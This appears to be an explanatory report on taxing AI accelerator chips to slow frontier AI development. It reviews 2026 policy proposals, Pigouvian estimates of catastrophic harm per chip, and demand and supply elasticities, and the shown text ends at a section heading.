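# Chip taxes as a way to slow frontier AI development

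## What a chip tax is and how it is meant to slow AI

A chip tax is a levy on the specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A government could collect it when a chip leaves the factory, when the manufacturer sells it, or when an importer brings it into the country. Most politicians who want to tax AI want to raise money or protect workers, but a chip tax could also slow AI development. If chips cost more, the leading companies might build dangerous systems later or more carefully.

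"Chip" here means an accelerator, a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Examples include the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Accelerators supply compute, the industry's word for both computing capacity and the amount of calculation done with it. People measure compute in chips or in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. CNAS (2025), a Washington security-policy think tank, describes amassing vast amounts of compute as the current way to build stronger AI.

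A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It spends part of its compute on training runs, which adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well and can occupy many thousands of chips for months. Its researchers also use compute to test ideas on smaller models and generate artificial training data. All of this is R&D compute. The rest of the developer's compute goes to inference, which means running a finished model to produce an answer or a piece of code for a customer. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that companies need GPUs for both training and inference. A tax collector who sees only the sale of a chip can't tell how the buyer will use it, so the tax falls on a hospital's diagnostic software as well as on the next frontier model.

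### Three terms from economics

An excise is a tax on one kind of good, rather than on income or on sales in general. Petrol duty is a common example, and Marquette Law School (2025) places it among the taxes governments use to influence behaviour.

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to other people, which economists call an externality. For example, a driver who enters a crowded city centre delays the drivers behind but pays nothing for it. A congestion charge equal to the cost of that delay makes the driver take it into account. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists several versions for AI, including taxes on the electricity that data centres use, on carbon emissions, or on the number of FLOP each company performs. A Pigouvian chip tax would equal the expected harm from one more chip, which is much harder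 to estimate than the cost of a traffic jam.

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought for a one per cent change in price. If a café raises its prices by 10 per cent and sells 5 per cent fewer coffees, the elasticity is 0.5. (Strictly it is minus 0.5, but it is easier to drop the sign.)

### From the tax to lower risk

A tax meant to slow AI relies on a chain of effects:

1. The tax raises the price that developers pay for chips.
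2. Developers buy fewer chips than they otherwise would.
3. With less compute for experiments and training, they produce capable models later.
4. The added time, or a change in how developers behave, lowers the risk.

Each step between the tax and lower risk can fail, and a weak effect at one step weakens those that follow. If sellers absorb a fifth of a 10 per cent tax by cutting their own prices, buyers pay 8 per cent more. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, purchases then fall by about 4 per cent. How much that drop would delay the next model, and how the delay would affect risk, have to be estimated separately.

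A chip tax with a high headline rate may barely raise the price that frontier developers pay. On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the kind of advanced semiconductors that AI data centres use. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) interprets the order as a duty on chips bound for China. On that reading, the tariff adds little to what American developers pay for chips.

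Even people who dislike these taxes disagree about how much they would reduce chip purchases. When the administration was planning wider chip tariffs in August, industry groups warned that the extra cost could lead companies to delay or shrink their data centres, according to The Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*. Industry groups have every reason to say so. But Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted that companies will build their data centres even without the subsidies they now get, because demand for AI is so strong, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. If losing a subsidy would not stop them, a modest tax might not either.

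A chip tax might not delay new models even if it reduces the number of chips developers buy. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, observe that the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Their concern is lost revenue, but this is a bigger problem if the goal is to slow AI, because a developer that gets the same capability from fewer chips avoids both the tax and the delay. A developer could also maintain the size of its training runs by diverting chips from serving customers. And a tax on sales does not apply to chips already in data centres.

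The least developed part of the case for a chip tax is how delay would make AI safer. Delay helps if researchers use the extra months to find faults, if legislators use them to write rules, or if weaker competition lets a company test for longer before release. It may do nothing, or do harm, if foreign rivals use the time to catch up. The tax could also create an overhang, in which better methods accumulate while chips are expensive and developers then advance suddenly once the tax ends.

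### Slowing AI, raising money and protecting jobs

Much of the confusion over AI taxes arises because people with different aims propose the same tax. Gordon and Patel point out that a tax can't both slow AI substantially and raise much money, because sharply cutting the use of AI destroys the tax base.

At a given rate, a chip tax raises less revenue the more it reduces purchases, so the goals of raising money and slowing AI conflict. Suppose a government taxes chips at 100 per cent, sellers leave their own prices unchanged, and the elasticity of demand, ε, is constant, so that a tax at rate *t* shrinks purchases to (1 + *t*)^−ε of their old level. With an elasticity of 0.5, purchases fall by about 29 per cent and the treasury collects about 71 per cent of what buyers used to spend on chips. With an elasticity of 2, purchases fall by 75 per cent and the treasury collects only 25 per cent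 of that earlier spending.

Protecting jobs is a different goal from slowing frontier development, though both involve less AI. Jobs depend on how widely businesses use existing models. A tax could delay the next frontier model by a year while existing models kept replacing clerks, and a tax on office use of AI could protect the clerks' jobs without affecting any training runs. In an article on the subject, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, one of the main sponsors of AI taxes in Congress, calls for an AI tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program", neither of which concerns the danger of frontier systems.

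Faivre and Cen do include that danger, listing systemic risks from rapid frontier development among the burdens that AI companies shift onto others, alongside water bills and lost creative work. They give three reasons for taxing AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute gains and losses, and to pay for oversight. They also point out that Congress can pass tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas many other kinds of regulation need a supermajority to get past a filibuster. This practical advantage may matter more than the theory, and someone who would prefer a licensing law might settle for a tax on that basis alone.

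### Chips, tokens and electricity

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups taxes on AI by what is taxed. Its chip taxes are a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. It lists the token tax under taxes on AI companies and their products, and the electricity tax under taxes on data centres. These taxes are easy to confuse because people use "compute tax", the phrase that caught on in 2026, for many different proposals, including some versions that data-centre operators would pay and others that users would pay.

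A token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. A tax on tokens sold to customers falls on inference. A developer that spends months training an unreleased model sells no tokens from it, so it owes no tax on it. A token tax is therefore a poor way to slow frontier development, except to the extent that it cuts the income that pays for training. Tokens are also hard to tax. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) how anyone could identify one token when software can multiply, divide and rearrange them without limit. Chips are easier to count, though people can smuggle them.

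An electricity tax applies to training and to chips that a company bought years ago, but it also applies to data centres that do nothing related to AI. Its main weakness as a way to slow AI is that it would be small compared with the price of the chips. In August 2026 Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced a bill to charge data centres of more than one megawatt 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy reports that Salinas projects it would raise $1.76 billion a year. An accelerator that draws one kilowatt around the clock uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, so the tax would add about $88 a year to the cost of running a device priced at tens of thousands of dollars. Even a 10 per cent chip tax would cost the buyer thousands of dollars, and the buyer would face the full amount when deciding whether to buy.

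### The compute-tax debate

The idea grew out of the "robot tax" that Bill Gates proposed in 2017 to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay. In 2025 the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggested a token tax, but mostly specialists discussed the subject until the spring of 2026. Many later writers quote the Wall Street Journal article *What Is a "Compute Tax" and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?*, listed under 6 May in the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's notice *Simon Johnson is quoted in this Wall Street Journal article* (2026).

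Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever". Critics of the idea report his remark differently: Albrecht writes in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that Johnson recommended the lever "to slow down automation", while Michel uses the milder wording that it was a lever "to consider" in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. Johnson was talking about automation, so his remark is not evidence that he wants to delay frontier models.

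Korinek told the Journal that the idea had been confined to "very select circles" half a year earlier and had since become much more mainstream, as PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) recounts. It would be easy to mistake this for support. In January Korinek (2026) had published a framework with Lockwood that separates taxes on final AI services from taxes on productive capital, and the two economists compared taxing compute to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They do allow that it may one day be desirable to tax the resources that very advanced AI systems accumulate. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, one of the frontier developers; the company had no say in the analysis.)

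Legislators followed over the summer. On 6 August Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would tax large AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever brings in more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2 and 3 per cent when unemployment is 5 per cent or less, with higher rates as unemployment rises. Senator Ron Wyden proposed a tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in the companies. Senator Mark Kelly's bill combines an AI usage tax with taxes on digital advertising and excess profits, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The sponsors present all of these as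 ways to share wealth or to help workers and communities.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a compute tax would slow productivity growth, drive investment abroad, do little for the tax base, and address a wave of unemployment that is unlikely to come. Only the point about investment bears directly on a tax meant to slow frontier AI. ITIF holds that American restraint would move AI development elsewhere without reducing its global pace. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* compares the proposal to a cigarette tax and objects that computing is not a vice, because the same chips serve medicine, translation and engineering. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist, said much the same to the Journal. This is a fair account of the harm the tax would do. But ITIF and the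 Reason Foundation weigh that harm against lost jobs and lost revenue, while a person who fears catastrophe from frontier systems would weigh it against something much worse.

### Has anyone proposed a chip tax to slow AI?

Some politicians who want to slow frontier AI have so far proposed measures other than a chip tax. In September Sanders and Casar, who both already had AI tax bills before Congress, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The House version would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would also ban any AI that surpasses people across most fields. Supporters cite warnings from AI researchers and industry leaders, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI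 in the US*. Sanders said that on the way to a cliff "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal". A chip tax could reasonably be described as easing up.

As of early December 2026, no American law or bill appears to tax chips in order to slow AI. It is less certain whether other countries have one. In 2024, Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, called for taxes on AI across Europe but admitted that he did not know how to design them.

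The chip levies that the United States has imposed or planned have other purposes. The January tariff is justified on national security grounds, and the tariffs planned in August would reward companies that build chip factories in America. The government also arranged to take a share of AI chip sales to China, a levy that the Tax Policy Center expects to encourage smuggling. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chip bills closest to passage in December are export controls aimed at China. On 20 November Trump threatened AI companies with "a tremendous tax", but only on data centres they build abroad, and he gave no details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*.

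Federal tax law currently makes chips cheaper to produce. The tax credit for building and equipping semiconductor plants is 35 per cent of qualified investment, up from 25 per cent when Congress created it in 2022, according to the Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*. Projects must begin construction by 31 December 2026 to qualify, but the leaders of both parties on the Senate Finance Committee want to extend the credit.

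## How high the tax should be, given the harm one more chip may do

In principle, a chip tax should follow the Pigouvian rule and charge the buyer for the harm the chip does to other people. Faivre and Cen apply this reasoning to catastrophes, such as a loss of control over AI systems or the use of AI to develop a bioweapon. They argue that frontier developers keep the profits from more powerful models while the rest of society, including later generations, shares the danger. Developers therefore ignore that danger when they decide how far to scale up. But setting the tax rate requires a numerical estimate of the harm, and Faivre and Cen call both the probability of such a disaster and the harm to expect from it "inherently speculative".

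### The formula

Take one extra chip. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which it raises the probability of a catastrophe, and *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, in dollars. The expected harm is Δ*p* × *L*. Part of that falls on the buyer, whose owners and staff would suffer along with everyone else. If the buyer already allows for an expected loss of *B*, then

tax per chip = Δ*p* × *L* − *B*

and dividing by the chip's price turns this into a percentage.

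*B* is tiny for a company that cares only about money. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion buys enough chips to raise the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. If a catastrophe would wipe the company out, its expected loss is $10 million, while the expected harm to the country is about $44 billion on the assumptions below. Executives who fear for their own families may be more careful, but the example leaves *B* out.

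### A worked example

Nvidia's data-centre business had revenue of $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $430 billion. This is a rough measure of chip sales, because it includes some ordinary processors and leaves out other makers' chips, such as Google's TPUs.

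If a catastrophe killed all 340 million Americans and each life were worth $13 million, the loss would be $4.4 quadrillion. American agencies put a dollar value on lives when they write safety rules, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that they routinely use $10 million or more. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to escape a one-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which values a life at $10 million.

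Suppose chip purchases rise by 10 per cent, or $43 billion, and the extra chips add 0.001 percentage points to the risk. The expected harm is $44 billion, so the tax should be about 103 per cent. If the same chips add 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm is $4.4 trillion and the tax should be about 10,300 per cent.

| Risk added by 10% more chips | Tax at $10 million per life | Tax at $13 million per life |
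|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 percentage points | 8% | 10% |
| 0.001 percentage points | 79% | 103% |
| 0.01 percentage points | 790% | 1,030% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 7,900% | 10,300% |

Raising the value of a life from $10 million to $13 million raises the tax by only 30 per cent, though counting everyone on Earth at the American value would multiply it by about 24. The assumed risk matters far more. The tax is comparable to an ordinary sales tax at the top of the table, but by the bottom a $40,000 chip would cost more than $4 million, which amounts to a ban.

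Strictly, the rule uses the harm done by the last chip that people still buy once the tax is in force. If danger climbs steeply with the number of chips, a tax that cuts purchases also makes that last chip less harmful, and the right rate is lower than the table suggests. (Steep harm is also an argument for capping chips instead of taxing them.)

The percentage would also fall as the market grew, because the calculation divides the same amount of harm by more dollars of chip sales. Data-centre revenue rose 21 per cent in one quarter, and three months earlier the same assumptions would have given a tax of 124 per cent. Nvidia expects total revenue of $130 billion next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). If data centres keep their share of it, the tax would be 91 per cent.

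A tax set as a percentage of a chip's price may not match the harm the chip could do. If next year's chip does twice the work for the same price, the tax stays the same in dollars even though the harm per chip may have doubled. If a shortage pushes up chip prices, the tax rises for reasons unrelated to safety. A fixed charge per unit of computing capacity would avoid part of this problem.

### Total risk and the risk from one more chip

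The size of a Pigouvian tax on chips depends on how much the total risk from AI changes when someone buys another chip. People usually argue about the total itself. Jones, for example, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent. If the risk rises in proportion to the number of chips, 10 per cent more chips add 0.1 points and the tax is 10,300 per cent. If 10 per cent more chips instead raise the risk only from 1 per cent to 1.001 per cent, the tax is 103 per cent. Two people who agree about the total risk can therefore disagree by a factor of 100 about the tax. Someone who thought catastrophe was certain however many chips were sold would have no reason to tax them except to postpone it.

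No one appears to have published an estimate of catastrophic risk per chip or per FLOP. Economists can estimate the harm from a tonne of sulphur because they have data on both sulphur emissions and illness, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with chip sales. Faivre and Cen suggest that a uniform rate can serve as a second-best approximation where the exact harm varies from case to case, but setting that rate would still require some estimate of the harm.

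Faivre and Cen also point to a harm that exists whether or not a catastrophe happens, which is that people are afraid and society spends effort responding to their fear. In principle, researchers could measure this harm today. But it would be an unreliable basis for a tax, because developers, they add, often benefit from claiming that their models are more powerful than others, and such claims can feed the fear.

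### How economists value existential risk

Economists have done more work on *L* than on Δ*p*. In Jones's model, a person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar spent that way is worth no more than a dollar of consumption. This gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *e* × *δ* × *v*

where *s* is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, *e* is the percentage fall in risk from 1 per cent more spending, *δ* is the risk that remains, and *v* is the value of future life in years of consumption. Jones first tries deliberately low values. He sets *e* at 0.01, *δ* at 1 per cent and *v* at 180, since $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The right-hand side comes to 1.8 per cent, so spending should be nearly 2 per cent of income.

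In Jones's fuller version, the best policy is to spend much more, 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. He assumes that the risk arrives after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The best spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

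These figures give no weight to future generations. When Jones counts one future generation the size of today's population, the average rises to 18.4 per cent. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during Covid-19, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount.

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports the same conclusion. The hypothetical planner in their model would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a long-run risk of extinction, even when that risk looks almost negligible, especially if the planner is patient and AI makes the economy grow fast.

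These results make it hard to dismiss a chip tax on the ground that the danger is too unlikely to matter, but they don't show how high the tax should be. Jones's model doesn't include chips, and the value of *e*, which describes how well safety spending works, is a guess. He ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs and spend the money on safety research, but he doesn't answer the question.

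If a 103 per cent tax applied to all of Nvidia's data-centre sales, sellers kept their pre-tax prices unchanged and the elasticity of demand was 0.5, purchases would fall by 30 per cent and the tax would raise about $310 billion a year, slightly more than 1 per cent of American GDP. In about 65 per cent of Jones's simulations, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP on safety. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 fiscal year. Safety researchers probably could not make good use of thirty thousand times as much.

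### A model with a tax in it

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) derive a tax in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. Nobody knows at first, but every year without a disaster makes one look less likely. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. It is therefore better to adopt the technology gradually, but companies adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

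The tax that corrects this for a given sector is

(yearly chance of a disaster that the sector can't reverse) × (yearly damage to society − yearly damage to the company) ÷ (discount rate − growth rate of the new technology)

This is the earlier formula with the damage added up over all future years. The discount rate is how much less people value next year's income than this year's.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50 per cent chance that a sector can't switch back. The yearly chance of a disaster hitting a sector that can't switch back is therefore 0.5 per cent at the start. If the damage would be four times the sector's yearly output and the company would bear half of it, then with a discount rate of 4 per cent and growth of 2.6 per cent, the tax is 71 per cent of the sector's output.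 With growth of 3.8 per cent, it is 500 per cent. The tax is much higher when progress is faster because damage grows with the technology's power. Adoption should also be slower, with full adoption taking almost 60 years at the higher growth rate, compared with about 40 at the lower one.

The tax need not stay that high. In the slower case it starts to fall by about 1.4 per cent a year, because growing confidence that no disaster is coming outweighs the growth in possible damage.

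Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits frontier development only loosely. It concerns how widely businesses use a technology, and it assumes that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. If developers learn about dangers mainly by building and testing systems, they learn less by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that possibility to later work.

One of Acemoglu and Lensman's results does apply to chip taxes. A single tax rate for every sector can delay adoption of a new technology, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt it. Companies will still move first into uses where they bear little of the damage, even if those uses are the worst for society. A chip tax has this defect because it charges a hospital and a weapons laboratory the same rate. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a uniform tax works better when combined with a temporary ban on the technology in the most dangerous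 sectors.

### Whether later chips add danger

Pigouvian taxes suit pollution because the thousandth car does about as much harm as the first. With AI, the first company to train a model at a new level of capability may expose the world to a new danger, while the tenth company to train a similar model may add much less. If so, a small share of chips would do most of the harm.

The best flat rate is then an average of the harms, with each group of buyers weighted by how many fewer chips it would buy because of the tax. Suppose one chip in ten is used to advance the frontier and does harm worth 1,000 per cent of its price, while the other nine do none. If both groups would cut their purchases by the same percentage, the best rate is 100 per cent. If frontier developers would cut theirs by only half as much, it falls to about 53 per cent. A government that can't aim the tax should therefore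 set it below the harm done by a frontier chip, even though this will overcharge most buyers and undercharge frontier developers.

But a company can use the same chip to serve customers this year and to train a frontier model next year. A company behind the frontier may also catch up if it gets more chips, and the leader may release its next model sooner as a result. And some dangers depend on how many copies of a model are running. A model that is good at breaking into computers can do more damage on 100,000 chips than on 100, even if it is two years old. The objection is a strong argument against charging every buyer 10,000 per cent, but it doesn't show that the harm from ordinary chips is zero.

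### Whether chips only bring danger forward

A high tax could be justified even if dangerous AI will arrive whatever happens and more chips only make it arrive sooner. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that advanced AI kills everyone when it arrives, and 10 per cent more chips bring it forward by one month. Jones treats the standard $13 million value of a life as that of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which comes to $325,000 a year. One month of life for 340 million people is then worth about $9.2 trillion. A 1 per cent chance of losing that month is an expected loss of $92 billion, which would justify a tax of more than 200 per cent on $43 billion of chips.

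The chips also bring forward the benefits of AI. In the other 99 cases out of 100, everyone gets advanced AI a month early. If that makes the month about 1 per cent better for them, after subtracting what they pay for the AI, the gain cancels the harm and the tax should be zero. People who expect AI to cure major diseases will think the gain is much larger than 1 per cent.

The case for the tax is stronger if delay also makes the arrival safer. Suppose again that 10 per cent more chips give the world one month less to prepare. If a month of safety work removes a thousandth of a 1 per cent risk, losing that month adds 0.001 percentage points to the risk, and the tax is 103 per cent. That rate of progress seems modest, whereas the 10,300 per cent tax would require safety work to remove a tenth of the whole risk every month, which is hard to believe. But if the total risk is 10 per cent, removing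 a thousandth of it each month would justify a tax of 1,030 per cent.

Delay could also make things worse. Jones describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on a "time of perils", in which people have technology that can destroy them but can't yet afford enough protection. If every year of that period carries some risk, it may be better to grow quickly and get through it. Δ*p* could then be negative, and it would make sense to subsidize chips. A chip tax makes sense only if more of the danger comes from reaching new capabilities before anyone is ready for them than from the years spent in a risky state.

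### Safety research and other benefits

Safety researchers also use chips to test models, study how models work internally and try out safeguards. A tax makes this work more expensive, so Δ*p* has to be the risk that the extra chips add minus the risk that safety experiments on them remove.

A government could return the revenue through a tax credit for safety work, or use it to buy chips for independent researchers. The credit would be easy to abuse. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can count as safety research and also improve the product, and a company would have every reason to call it safety research. Buying chips for outside researchers seems safer, though these researchers would often need access to the companies' models too.

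Albrecht goes further and suggests that the right tax on compute may be below zero. One reason is that chip makers learn by making chips, which lowers the price for later buyers. The other is that computing, like steam or electricity, leads to inventions in other industries that neither the chip maker nor the first buyers get paid for. But he concedes that nearly all the learning may stay inside Nvidia, in which case it isn't an externality, and he distrusts externality arguments in general because people can use them to assert anything.

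The benefits Albrecht describes should be subtracted from the tax. If each chip produces unpaid benefits worth half its price, a tax of 103 per cent falls to 53 per cent, and a tax of 10 per cent becomes a subsidy of 40 per cent. A tax of 10,300 per cent falls only to 10,250 per cent. Jones similarly found in earlier work that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Only the benefits that buyers don't already profit from should lower the tax, but in medicine those could be large. Albrecht's example of cheaper future chips supports a lower tax less clearly, because they help the next frontier training run as well as the hospital. Someone who fears such runs would count part of that benefit as a harm.

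Nvidia's profits are another reason for a lower rate. The basic formula works when a chip sells for about what it costs to make. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, was 74.8 per cent. Buyers therefore already pay about four times those costs, and they buy fewer chips than they would at cost. If a chip sells for $100, costs $25 to make and does $103 of harm, the buyer should pay $128 to cover both, so the tax should be $28. That is probably too low, because when factories are at full capacity an extra chip for one buyer means one fewer for another, but a government that ignored the markup would still set the tax too high.

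### Setting a rate when people disagree about the risk

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a Pigouvian tax can work properly here, because developers hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator can't observe them. A developer who already fears a disaster needs a lower tax than one who thinks the danger is imaginary, but both pay the same one. They prefer a procedure in which the regulator decides whether a system can be released immediately or must first go through a controlled trial, and then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw it.

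How much this matters depends on *B*. If developers consider only their own profits, *B* is close to zero and a single tax rate suits all of them. If some hold back out of fear and others don't, a single rate will be too high for the first group and too low for the second.

Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, propose a rate that changes with the evidence on jobs, taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise. In their model, any fixed rate does serious damage if the guess behind it is wrong, while the adjustable one helps whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive. Governments publish wage figures regularly, but there is no such series of readings before a catastrophe. A government could tie a chip tax to tests for dangerous capabilities instead, though it would still have to decide how many percentage points a failed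 test should add to the tax.

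## How far chip purchases fall when the price rises

A tax of 10,300 per cent would stop almost everyone buying chips. The effect of a 25 or 100 per cent tax is much harder to predict, because it depends on how sellers respond as well as buyers. A seller with a full order book and a large profit margin can cut its pre-tax price to keep its customers. Buyers then pay little more than before and buy nearly as many chips.

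### The formula

Let *D* be the price elasticity of demand and *S* the elasticity of supply, the percentage rise in the number of chips on offer when the seller's price rises by 1 per cent. If sellers compete with one another and both elasticities are constant, a tax at rate *t* changes the quantity *Q* as follows:

change in ln *Q* = −[*D* × *S* ÷ (*D* + *S*)] × ln(1 + *t*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Let *x* be the fall in ln *Q*. Buyers cut their purchases by this much when the log of the price they pay rises by *x* ÷ *D*, and sellers cut their sales by this much when the log of the price they receive falls by *x* ÷ *S*. The two changes must add up to the tax, so *x* ÷ *D* + *x* ÷ *S* = ln(1 + *t*). Solving for *x* gives the formula.

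With a 100 per cent tax and a demand elasticity (*D*) of 1, the fall in purchases depends on supply. If factories can make any number of chips at the same cost, the buyer's price doubles and purchases halve. If the supply elasticity (*S*) is 0.25, purchases fall by only 13 per cent, because sellers cut their pre-tax price by 43 per cent and buyers pay only 15 per cent more. If the number of chips is fixed, purchases don't fall at all. A chip that used to sell for $40,000 still costs the buyer $40,000, but the seller keeps $20,000 and the government gets the rest.

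This table gives the fall in purchases after a 100 per cent tax:

| Demand elasticity | Supply fixed | *S* = 0.25 | *S* = 1 | Supply perfectly elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 11% | 21% | 29% |
| 1 | 0% | 13% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 14% | 37% | 75% |

When supply is tight, how badly companies want chips hardly affects how far purchases fall, although arguments about AI taxes mostly focus on it. With a supply elasticity (*S*) of 0.25, quadrupling the demand elasticity increases the fall in purchases from 11 to 14 per cent, and even infinitely elastic demand would increase it only to 16 per cent.

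The formula treats the tax as worldwide. A single country faces a much more elastic supply, since Nvidia can send its chips elsewhere.

### Data centres and market power

Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, which also needs a building, power, cooling and a network. Suppose chips make up 60 per cent of the cost and the other parts keep their prices. If a tax doubles the price of chips, the data centre costs 60 per cent more. With an elasticity of 1 for data centres as a whole, companies build 37.5 per cent fewer of them, compared with 50 per cent fewer if chips were the only cost. The *D* in the formula should therefore be smaller than the elasticity of demand for computing capacity. (It rises again if companies can make do with fewer new chips per building, for instance by running old ones for longer, but then compute falls by less than chip purchases do.)

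Nvidia's market power is harder to allow for. The formula assumes that sellers compete and charge roughly what it costs them to make one more chip, but Nvidia charges about four times its direct costs. That margin gives it room to absorb a tax, though it may choose to pass the tax on to buyers instead.

Suppose a chip costs Nvidia $25 and Nvidia maximizes its profit by charging $100. The elasticity of demand at that price is then about 1.33. If the elasticity is the same at every price, Nvidia keeps charging $100 after a 100 per cent tax, so buyers pay $200 and purchases fall by 60 per cent. If demand is a straight line through the same starting point, Nvidia cuts its price to $56.25, so buyers pay $112.50 and purchases fall by 17 per cent. Both demand curves fit Nvidia's present price and margin equally well, so a government can't use the margin to predict which result a tax would have.

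The figure of 1.33 is weak evidence about demand. Some buyers who leave Nvidia would go to Google or another chip maker, so the elasticity for all accelerators is lower. Nvidia may also charge less than it could, to keep customers loyal. According to Mint, Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent in the current quarter. At that margin, it could still halve its prices and cover its direct costs.

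### What the market for tokens shows about demand

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) contains the most careful measurement of how AI customers respond to price, though it covers tokens rather than chips. The researchers collected daily prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-source model, which anyone can download and run, and charge different prices for it, so the researchers could see how usage differed when one host was cheaper than another for an identical product. They couldn't do this for closed models, because hosts nearly always charge the same price for those.

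The estimates use 32,539 daily observations and hold constant each host's speed, response delay and maximum prompt length. Comparing all the models available on a given date gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models both cost more and attract more users. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. The strictest version, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts and daily swings in a model's popularity, gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

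Demirer and colleagues call these estimates preliminary. Their main worry is price endogeneity, meaning that prices don't move independently of demand. A host may raise its price because it is busy, or cut it while changing something else that users care about. They write that they "cannot fully eliminate" this problem. Some of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which takes price into account when a user lets it pick the host.

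An elasticity of 1.11 is probably too high for a chip tax. A customer who switches to a cheaper host is still using AI, and a tax that raised every host's costs would leave no cheaper host to switch to. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller, at least in the short run. They think it could be larger over several years, since firms take time to decide what to use AI for. Chips also make up only part of the price of a token, which lowers the elasticity for chips further. These estimates don't cover training, which a tax meant to slow frontier development most needs to affect.

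### Cheaper AI multiplies use, and developers buy at any price

Two claims about AI demand are very common, and they have opposite implications for a chip tax.

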